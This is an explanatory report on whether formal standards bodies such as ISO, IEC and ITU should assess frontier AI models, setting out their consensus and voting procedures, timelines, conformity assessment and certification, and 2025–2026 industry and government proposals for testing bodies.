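# Should standards bodies assess frontier AI models?

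## The proposal and the organisations it concerns

Standards bodies publish agreed technical rules, such as the dimensions of a shipping container, the security controls a company should apply to its data, or the way to measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Laboratories, inspectors and auditors outside these bodies do most of the checking for compliance.

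Checking is less settled in artificial intelligence (AI). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that developers currently decide whether outsiders can test their leading models, and grant access one release at a time under a non-disclosure agreement. One proposed solution is for standards bodies to publish regular assessments of these models. This proposal is hard to judge as it stands, because people use "standards body" for at least seven kinds of organisation and "assess" for several jobs.

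### Frontier models, standards and assessments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that qualified last year may not qualify now, and no threshold is universally accepted. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's laboratory Google DeepMind, wants a new body to set one using capability benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), as Fortune (2026) reported. That body would then both assess frontier models and decide which developers had to submit to assessment.

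The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that ISO/IEC (2004) published and have since reviewed and confirmed. It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The document provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for "common and repeated use", with the aim of achieving "the optimum degree of order in a given context". Guide 2 also has a broader term, "normative document", which also covers technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations, according to *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a Croatian glossary from HZN.

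The definition excludes a developer's own safety policy, since no recognised body approved it. It also excludes test results, because one model's score in one week is not a rule for repeated use. Standards bodies that published assessments would therefore be publishing something other than standards, and their experience with standards does not automatically carry over to assessments.

Some scholars define "standard" more broadly. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, cite Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's definition, which covers rules from any expert body, including business consortia and open-source communities. They don't adopt it because it covers too many kinds of document. ISO made a similar distinction in *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), which says that private standards may suit their purpose well but do not follow the disciplines that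 bind formal international standards. The narrower sense is more useful for the proposal, because the main reason to involve ISO or IEC is the trust that their formal procedure has earned.

An assessment is a judgement about a model or its developer, based on tests or other evidence and reported in a stated form. It can include a benchmark score, which measures the model, or an auditor's finding about the company's procedures. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, concerns the company. According to the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025), it requires an organisation to show that it can evaluate and mitigate risks, keep good records about its data and communicate clearly with partners and customers, and independent auditors can verify that it does. A developer could pass such an audit even if no outsider had measured what its newest model can do.

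### Who gets called a standards body

ISO and IEC are federations of national bodies, each of which is the one organisation that represents its country and casts its vote. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) reports that ISO has 170 national bodies as members and has produced more than 25,000 standards and related documents. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology and coordinates about 30,000 experts. The two share a committee for AI, in which Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers.

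The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong. Founded in 1865, it sets standards and coordinates the use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits. Its AI standards deal mainly with AI inside telecommunications networks.

Europe's most important regional standards bodies for AI are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards for the part of the EU's AI Act that governs high-risk systems. For general-purpose models the Commission turned to a code of practice, which the International Chamber of Commerce describes as a bridge until formal standards are available.

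The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that publishes standards. Its project P3419 is to set criteria for evaluating large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and so is closer to the subject than most formal standards work. The American National Standards Institute represents the United States in ISO and accredits other organisations to write American standards. The accredited organisation for information technology is the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS).

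Despite its name, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement institute, a US government laboratory that develops measurement methods and may test products itself. It has no vote in ISO but contributes to the committees' work, for instance through "zero drafts", preliminary texts that a wide range of people can comment on before a formal committee takes them up. NIST also houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until this year was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISSI evaluates AI models and reports on some of them. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

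The last group is the industry consortia. The engineering consortium MLCommons maintains benchmarks for the performance and safety of AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, publishes technical reports on safety practice. Neither produces standards in the Guide 2 sense, but Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, heard that such documents often serve the same purpose in practice. The consortia work faster than the formal bodies and are closer to the developers.

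Most of the organisations with a recognised procedure for setting standards do not employ the people who test frontier models. The 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that government institutes feed what they learn into international standards, because they have in-house technical experts and a mandate to work internationally. Roberts and Ziosi found little of this happening. MLCommons had a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, while the institutes' ties to standards bodies looked weak.

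### Three versions of the proposal

Refrigerator testing shows how the work is normally divided. Experts who meet through IEC agree on how to measure a refrigerator's electricity use, including how warm the test room should be and how long the test should last. A laboratory then tests a particular model this way and records the result. Shoppers see that result on an energy label or in a consumer magazine that compares many models. IEC also runs schemes in which laboratories check electrical goods against its standards, but it does not tell the public which refrigerator to buy.

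Testing can also begin without a standards body. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, a name German inspection companies still use.

Applied to AI, the same three jobs give three versions of the proposal.

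| | Who writes the test method | Who runs the tests | Who publishes the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator today | IEC | Manufacturers and laboratories | Manufacturers, on labels; consumer magazines |
| Method-only version | Standards body | Anyone who follows the method | Whoever ran the tests |
| Publishing version | Standards body | Accredited laboratories | Standards body |
| Testing version | Standards body | Standards body | Standards body |

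The method-only version is closest to what ISO and IEC already do. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) makes a related proposal for a board that would develop methods for auditing AI and revise them as the technology changes. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that the traditional bodies can develop even the methods. They point out that a standard for a shipping container gives enough detail to build and test one, but a standard for advanced AI does not, because test methods change faster than committees reach agreement and some properties of a model appear only after people start using it. They would have ISO and IEC write higher-level rules for processes and management, and leave detailed test specifications to groups such as MLCommons and the government institutes.

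Their evidence comes from one case, fairness in language models, where countries disagree about the goal itself. One interviewee noted that a common American rule of thumb for fair selection would be illegal to apply in Britain. Countries may agree more easily on how to test whether a model can break into a computer network, but the problem of speed would remain.

In the publishing version, the standards body would also collect results and publish them in a common format. It would accept results only from accredited laboratories, which an outside authority has formally recognised as competent. It would have to decide what a report must contain, which findings are too dangerous to publish, and what to do when two laboratories disagree. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a somewhat different design that also keeps the jobs apart, with safety specifications, shared testing infrastructure and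 evaluation each organised and funded separately. AI companies would not fund the specifications, but they could pay for the shared infrastructure through a body such as MLCommons.

Hassabis's plan comes nearest to the testing version. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, calls for a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokers, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. The new body would write the assessment protocols and run safety and security tests itself, with help from government laboratories on national security. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.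 Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that participation would later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

The step from publishing to testing is much larger than the step before it. A body that writes methods needs experts and meeting rooms, while one that tests models needs access to them, sometimes before release, along with computing power and specialists whom the developers also want to hire. For this reason, Hassabis expects the funding to be "substantial" and to come mostly from industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that an organisation with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A simpler objection to combining the jobs is that if the people who write a test are the only ones who run it, no outsider could notice that the test is a bad one.

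### Why the question is live in late 2026

The formal bodies had begun to coordinate on AI before the companies took up the idea. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called on standards organisations to work together on AI. On 2 December 2025 ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement at a summit in South Korea that drew more than 300 participants from 65 countries. In it they made four commitments:

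- to bring "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, that is, a technology's effects on people and society as well as its engineering
- to deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community, drawn from many interests, that develops and applies AI standards
- to enhance cooperation between the public and private sectors on building skills and capacity in AI.

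None of the four involves testing models or publishing results, so asking the three organisations to assess frontier models would go beyond what they have offered. They already cooperate under the name World Standards Cooperation, as ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* explains, and the statement extends that cooperation on AI.

The companies' interest is more recent, and their leaders do not all want the same thing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by September the three companies were planning their own standards authority, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. 李's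 *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same plan, described a working group still debating whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to others. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails, not whether AI needs them.

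On 21 September 2026 the leaders of some twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before deployment, for common standards, and for UN members to explore a new international institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China, which together are home to most frontier developers, was on the published list.

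On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies went a little further in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google. Their plan is close to the publishing version, but it involves no standards body. They saw a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, in making results comparable. They did not mention ISO, IEC or ITU, or settle who would write the common format.

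## Consensus: how a standards body writes a standard

ISO and IEC already have a procedure for agreeing on documents like the common reporting format the Paris signatories want. It exists to get rival companies and governments to accept one text, which takes time.

The rules are in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives. ISO/IEC (2026) released a new edition this year, and Rossi (2026), an ISO director, told national bodies in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that it would take effect on 5 October. For the first time, ISO and IEC follow one set of rules, which also covers their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, and that committee's AI subcommittee, SC 42.

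### From proposal to published standard

ISO/IEC 26200 is a proposal for an International Standard on evaluating large language models. To become one, it would have to go through the following stages.

| Stage | Text | What it takes to move on | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and experts from at least five of them | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
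| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in a working group | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | The same two thresholds | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | Correction of errors only | Up to 6 weeks |

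"Participating members" are the national bodies signed up to work actively in the committee. A country that votes against a proposal has to give a reason, or its vote does not count. The five countries that supply experts must also vote in favour, so a proposal can fail because too few countries are willing to do the work. Voting on the proposal for 26200 closed on 9 December 2025, and four months later the project was still at that stage.

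If the committee accepts a proposal, a project leader and the nominated experts write a working draft. The committee's members then comment on it, and the committee has to respond to every comment. This repeats until the chair finds that the members agree. The chair can skip this committee stage if the working group's experts already agree.

The enquiry draft goes to every national body, including those outside the committee. Each can vote yes, vote no or abstain, but can't make a yes conditional on changes. A no vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, the national bodies usually vote on a final draft, to which nobody can make further technical changes.

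At their default lengths, the four rounds of voting and comment take 38 weeks in total. The shortest route, with an eight-week vote on the proposal and no committee draft or final draft, still takes 20 weeks for its two votes. Writing the text and settling disagreements take additional time.

ISO and IEC also limit how long a standard can take to develop. If 26200 had entered the work programme on the day voting closed, they would cancel it automatically unless it reached the enquiry stage by June 2028 and the approval stage by December 2028. The committee could ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend testing a method against each other does not count towards the limit. This exception is sensible for a standard on testing AI, but a carefully tested method may arrive even later as a result.

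### What a minority can do

The Directives take their definition of consensus from Guide 2, which also defines a standard. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

The committee's leadership makes most of the judgements. Opposition is "sustained" if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it in minuted meetings and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee wants. The leadership decides who counts as an important part. If it decides that the objectors don't count as one, it records their objection and carries on. Otherwise, it has to try in good faith to resolve the matter, but it doesn't have to succeed. The objectors can appeal. If it is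 unclear whether members agree on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote can be enough.

Objectors have more power once formal voting begins. An enquiry draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If all 45 participating members of SC 42 vote and no other country does, twelve countries can stop a draft that the other 33 support. Abstentions are not counted, so if 20 of the 45 abstain, seven votes against are enough. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from the Global South often abstain because they are less involved in the work, and this gives more weight to the countries that do vote.

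Two members are enough to delay a draft. After a round of comments, the committee's secretariat may propose to send the draft on to enquiry. If two participating members disagree within eight weeks, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. If the meeting doesn't settle the matter, a new draft follows within 12 weeks, and members get at least eight more weeks to comment on it. A few rounds like this can bring a project close to its cancellation date.

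The deadline and the voting rules also give a chair a reason to soften a disputed clause or leave it out. The committee can instead publish a Technical Specification, which has a lower status than an International Standard, while it keeps looking for agreement. Such compromises may be acceptable for a test method, because a method that defines how to record a test but sets no pass mark is still useful.

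Assessing a particular model is different from writing a standard. If a laboratory finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, objections from twelve countries are no reason to weaken the finding. Even the shortest route would delay publication of the result by about five months. A standards body that published assessments would therefore need a separate procedure for them, and it couldn't rely on consensus to make them trustworthy.

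### Who takes part and who pays

Each country has one vote in SC 42. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts took part in the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Outside organisations can join as liaisons, which may comment but not vote. The highest category of liaison can propose new work. It is open only to not-for-profit organisations with members worldwide or across a broad region, so an AI company has to work through a national body or an association.

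China has become one of the most active countries in developing international AI standards. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports figures that a Chinese regulator announced in November. Of the 78 standards, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 are for particular sectors. The count does not show China's share of all AI standards, and it seems to include unfinished work. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a Chinese account of the same briefing, lists among its examples a smart-city project that had only just been approved to start. The article also quotes a Chinese standards official as saying that EU bodies have adopted a Chinese-led data-quality standard as a technical reference for assessing compliance.

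The country that proposes a standard nominates the project leader and usually supplies the first draft or outline, so it has a good deal of influence over what the other countries discuss. Leading a project brings no extra votes, however, and the Directives require project leaders to set aside their national position.

National bodies' dues pay for most of the work of the ISO and IEC offices in Geneva. Under the Directives, travel and experts' time also count as costs of the system, and employers commonly pay them. Sales of standards bring in more money. ISO and IEC own the copyright, and national bodies may republish the standards as national ones. ISO/IEC (2025) charge 159 Swiss francs for *Overview of testing AI systems*, a Technical Specification whose draft was 34 pages. Assessments of frontier models would be hard to fund through sales, since the public benefits only if people can read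 them freely.

Anyone can look up a project's title, scope and stage online, and some national bodies invite the public to comment on proposals. But Roberts and Ziosi found that many standards bodies do not reveal who proposed a standard or who helped to draft it. They also found no public data on which companies use which standards.

### What the insiders said

Because so little is public, Roberts and Ziosi relied on interviews with 50 experts. They chose people with different positions, including those who write formal standards, members of rival organisations such as business consortia, and users of standards in government and companies. This range matters because people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation getting the work. One interviewee said that "to some standards-makers, everything looks like a nail". A sample like this is good for identifying problems,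 but it can't show how common each opinion is among people who work on standards.

The interviewees thought well of the formal bodies' reputation and procedures, but said that few companies used the international AI standards, apart from ISO/IEC 42001. People felt overwhelmed by the choice between formal standards and the guidance from consortia and government institutes. Some doubted that certifying a language model would be worth much, because the model might change soon afterwards.

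They also had doubts about how the process handles questions of value. Committees expect people to argue on technical grounds, and a vote against a draft doesn't count unless it comes with technical comments. A country that rejects a draft's idea of fairness therefore has to turn its objection into a technical one. An existing ISO/IEC report on bias in AI avoids the problem by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy, without dealing directly with fairness.

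The third difficulty was participation. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another said that big technology companies pay specialists to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some of these companies also place experts in several countries' committees, which gives them influence over more than one vote. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI, however, were largely absent.

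The last problem was speed. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months, and attempts to include more people had slowed some work because newcomers reopened questions that were almost settled. Making the committees more representative can therefore conflict with making them faster.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three ways to respond. Newer organisations could replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards for their networks to connect, while AI safety standards mostly protect other people and so give companies less reason to cooperate. The formal bodies could instead speed up, but this might weaken the consensus process and still leave them slower than the consortia. Because of these drawbacks, Roberts and Ziosi chose a third option, a division of labour in which ISO and IEC take "trailing-edge" issues,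 on which practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" ones to partners. They did not design their one case, fairness in language models, to be representative.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts settled issues from unsettled ones in more detail, using three categories: problems where scientists haven't reached agreement, problems where new practices clash with established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but do it badly. A standards committee is well placed to reconcile practices or write down what people already agree on. It can't resolve a scientific disagreement by voting, and scientists still haven't reached agreement on many questions about testing frontier models.

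### Current work on testing

SC 42 has also taken up some unsettled issues. It is responsible for the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, and American experts have begun a separate project on frontier risk.

| Project | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered in April 2025; still an approved work item in August 2026 |
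| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing generative AI that takes in and produces text | Registered in September 2025; still at the first project stage in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluation of large language models | Voting on the proposal closed in December 2025 |
| INCITS 594 | Framework for managing the risks of frontier AI | Call for participants in June 2026 |

Part 8, which Singapore proposed, is the most relevant to assessments of frontier models. It covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. According to ISO/IEC's proposal for it, there is "little consistency" in how people conduct such assessments, and industry, including model developers, is increasingly asking for a standard. The aim is to make results reproducible and easier to compare.

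The same proposal rules out technical details such as a minimum number of prompts. Two laboratories could both follow part 8 while one tried a hundred prompts and the other a hundred thousand, and the second would be much more likely to find a rare failure. The red teaming in part 8 also covers only attacks through prompts, not others such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Somebody else would have to supply the technical details, as Roberts and Ziosi expect.

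The title of 26200 makes it sound closer to the proposal than it is. Its scope concentrates on open language models and excludes proprietary ones. As written, it wouldn't cover the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which keep those models' weights private. The committee could widen the scope, but only with a two-thirds majority.

The American project deals more directly with frontier AI. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), INCITS is writing a framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems, with a focus on cyber and biological threats. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) points out that existing standards on AI risk predate general-purpose AI and are updated less regularly than developers' own safety frameworks. Developers, in turn, could learn from the well-tested terms and practices of risk management in fields such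 as aviation and medical devices.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several leading developers, supports the INCITS project. This suggests developers have become more interested in formal standards since Roberts and Ziosi did their interviews. But the project deals with how a company manages risk, so even a finished standard would not by itself give a laboratory a method for measuring a model's abilities.

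### A standard's timetable and the models released meanwhile

Developers released several frontier models while the red-teaming specification, ISO/IEC 42119-7, was in development. The specification entered the work programme on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 the next day. Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with GPT-5 in August and Google with Gemini 3 in November. In late August 2026, after 16 months, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the German national body DIN, still listed the specification as an approved work item. Under the current rules, it could stay in development until April 2028 before being cancelled automatically.

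A finished text can take months to publish. ISO/IEC released the draft of part 2 in May 2025 and moved it to the publication stage on 5 August (ISO/IEC, 2025), two days before GPT-5 was released. The specification went on sale in November.

Some standards stay current when new models appear. Part 7 is meant to apply to any AI technology, and much of its advice on planning a red-teaming exercise should hold for models that don't exist yet. Part 8 is more likely to go out of date because it covers systems that take in and produce text. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* gives Part 8's starting date as 12 September 2025. By July 2026, the network of government AI institutes was discussing the difficulties of evaluating agents, which use software and other tools as well as answering questions, a topic included in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions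 in AI measurement* (2026). Text-based tests remain useful for agents, but they miss some of what can go wrong when a model acts.

European standards have been slow too, even when a law depends on them. The European Commission wanted the standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act by the end of April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed that date. Some international texts that Europe is adopting will take longer still. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), a draft on the quality of AI systems, finished its enquiry in March 2026 and is planned for publication in July 2027. An amendment by ISO/IEC (2025) that adds generative AI to the basic vocabulary is due as a European standard in March 2027, more than four years after the launch of ChatGPT.

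Legal pressure can make companies want a standard, since following one may help them show that they comply with the law, but it does not make committee members agree any sooner.

### Faster routes

ISO and IEC also have quicker routes. A committee can publish a working draft as a Technical Specification or a Publicly Available Specification if the market needs it. Outside organisations can submit their own specifications for approval, and some texts can go through a fast-track procedure. Roberts and Ziosi think these routes are still slow compared with AI development, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own preferences approved.

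The 42119 series supports their point about speed. Parts 2, 7 and 8 are all Technical Specifications, one of the lighter forms, and part 7 has still taken more than a year. A lighter form removes some of the voting, but experts still have to write the text and agree on it.

Another reply is to start outside the formal bodies. The network of government AI institutes finished its first document on best practice in evaluation in July 2026. In October the UK's AI Security Institute announced a broader plan. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with developers and other partners on better practices, which "could later inform formal technical standards", but it is not trying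 to make them mandatory.

This order of work makes sense for methods that change quickly. Testers can try a practice on real models and correct it within months, and a committee can later standardise the parts that have lasted. But until a committee formally approves the guidance, countries outside the small group of institutes have no vote on it, and critics don't have the right of appeal they would have in ISO or IEC. Developers who help write it may also have more influence than they would in a larger committee.

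Someone would then have to propose the practice as a formal standard. A national government institute doesn't qualify for the kind of liaison that can propose new work, because it has no international membership. The UK institute would need the British national body, or another organisation with the right to make proposals, to submit its work. The text would face the same voting thresholds as any other, but a method that several countries' institutes had already tried should meet fewer technical objections.

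## Conformity assessment: who writes the rules, who tests and who certifies

Conformity assessment means showing, by testing, inspection, audit or certification, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Publishing a standard is a separate job and doesn't show that any product follows it. Several kinds of organisation share the work of conformity assessment, and most of them follow ISO and IEC standards written for the purpose. A standards body that wanted to assess frontier models would have to do some of this work itself or find others to do it.

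### From the laboratory to the accreditation body

A laboratory measures a refrigerator's electricity use. A product certifier can then compare the result with the standard and issue a certificate for the refrigerator. Some buyers care more about the manufacturer, so another kind of certifier audits the manufacturer's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes it uses to pursue its objectives.

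Laboratories and certifiers can be incompetent or biased, so accreditation bodies check them. Examples include the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and, in the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). When checking a laboratory, accreditation bodies often consider its performance in a proficiency test, in which an organiser gives several laboratories the same item to measure and compares their results.

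| Organisation | Standard it follows | What it would do for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Test laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measure how well the model finds flaws in software |
| Proficiency test organiser | ISO/IEC 17043 | Give several laboratories the same version of the model and compare their results |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify that one version of the model meets a standard |
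| Management system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Audit how the developer manages risk |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Check that the laboratory or certifier is competent |

CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, writes the general standards for this work and promotes mutual recognition between countries, according to iTeh's *ISO/CASCO*. Recognition depends on accreditation bodies evaluating one another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over this system on 1 January 2026, replacing separate organisations for laboratories and certifiers. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* reports that it brings together accreditation bodies and other interested organisations from 142 countries. The aim is for other countries to accept a laboratory's results after it has been accredited once. A laboratory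 that tested frontier models could use the same arrangement, so governments wouldn't have to negotiate a new one.

Accreditation is usually optional for certifiers. ISO advises customers to check for it but adds that a certifier without it isn't necessarily disreputable. A manufacturer can also declare that its own product meets a standard. Frontier developers' safety reports resemble such declarations, except that the developers mostly choose the requirements too.

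### Why ISO does not certify

ISO develops standards but issues no certificates, and it doesn't let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. It tells companies to go to an external certifier, without explaining why it doesn't certify them itself.

One possible reason is the principle that the author of a rule should not judge who complies with it. An author who sold certificates might write requirements that bring in more audits, or be slow to admit that a requirement doesn't work. But some other standards bodies do certify companies, so this isn't a general principle of the system. BSI is Britain's national standards body and its member in ISO. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* offers customers the AI management standard, training in its use, an assessment before certification, and certification. Ireland's national standards authority, NSAI, also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

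The rules for certifiers don't contain the principle either. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, reproduces them. The rules forbid a certifier to advise a client on its management system or carry out the client's internal audits, because the certifier would then be judging its own work. The forbidden activities don't include helping to write a general standard.

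Practical reasons better explain why ISO doesn't issue certificates, although ISO doesn't cite them. If it sold certificates, it would compete with members such as BSI and NSAI. It would also need auditors around the world and insurance against the damage a careless audit can cause.

The system is stricter about accreditation. ISO/IEC 17011 bars an accreditation body from offering the services it accredits others to provide. BSI can help write a standard and certify companies to it because UKAS, a separate organisation, checks BSI's work as a certifier. The same arrangement could make the publishing and testing versions of the proposal acceptable in principle. A body like the one Hassabis wants would need an outside organisation with the expertise and authority to check its testing.

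### What Anthropic's certificate covers

On 13 January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it had an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a certifier with ANAB accreditation. Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating the risks of its AI systems, and hoped it would reassure the public about its commitment to safety.

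Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its management system and doesn't establish that any Claude model is safe. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud business and IBM are also certified. Customers can't use these certificates to compare how dangerous the companies' models are.

An audit takes place in two stages. In the first, auditors look mainly at documents and readiness. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* puts this stage at one or two days. In the second, which typically lasts one to three weeks, they interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the system works as described. They can ask how a developer decides which dangerous abilities to test for, but they don't have to repeat the tests.

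The company may also tell the certifier beforehand that source code, raw data or other records are too sensitive to share. The certifier then has to decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them, and if it can't, the audit may not go ahead. The certificate can cover as little as a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

After the first audit, certifiers normally return at least once a year and repeat the full certification in the third year, but developers may release new models sooner. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 only four months after announcing its certificate. Under NABCB's checklist, a client must report changes that may affect its management system. The examples include new owners, new key staff and major changes to processes, but not new products. This makes sense because the certificate covers processes,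 which ought to work for the next model as well as the current one, but it means a valid certificate may be older than every model the company sells.

ISO and IEC have tried to prevent misunderstandings. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The general rules also prohibit certifiers' marks on products and laboratory test reports, so a developer couldn't put Schellman's mark on a report of a model's test results.

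ISO/IEC 42001 is an example of the method-only version. ISO and IEC wrote the requirements, and private companies do the checking. The publishing version would be difficult under this arrangement, because certifiers have to keep what they learn about a client confidential, apart from items they have told the client they will publish. On request, they disclose whether a certificate is valid, who holds it, and what standard and activities it covers, but not what the auditors found. A scheme that published findings about frontier models would have to make developers agree to publication as a condition of taking part.

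### Who may audit an AI company

ANSI reports that ANAB began its accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, a month after the standard came out. No published standard then set out what an auditor of AI management systems should know. ISO/IEC (2025) published one, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers.

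Under ISO/IEC 42006 each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to a university degree
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems
- supervised experience from at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems in the past five years.

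The experience can come from auditing other kinds of management system, such as those for product quality or information security. The team as a whole must also understand machine learning, bias, data quality and risk assessment, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

These qualifications are reasonable for auditing how a company makes decisions, but they don't include experience of testing what a frontier model can do. A team that met all of them might have no member who could judge a developer's tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons. The team could bring in a technical expert, but the expert would have to work under an auditor's direction.

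Canada's experience suggests that accreditation bodies can start before the standards are final. The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, and later moved the accreditation to the final text. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes the earlier pilot that gave the council enough evidence to do this. One part of the pilot assessed an organisation's management system, and the other reviewed AI products and services under rules based on ISO/IEC 17065. The council concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and recommended supplementing it for higher-risk uses with schemes that have testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety programmes do.

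### IEEE and NIST

IEEE both writes standards and runs a certification programme for AI, called CertifAIEd, whereas ISO keeps these jobs separate. The programme has criteria for accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. IEEE trains and authorises assessors, who judge particular AI systems against the criteria, and a system that passes can carry an IEEE mark.

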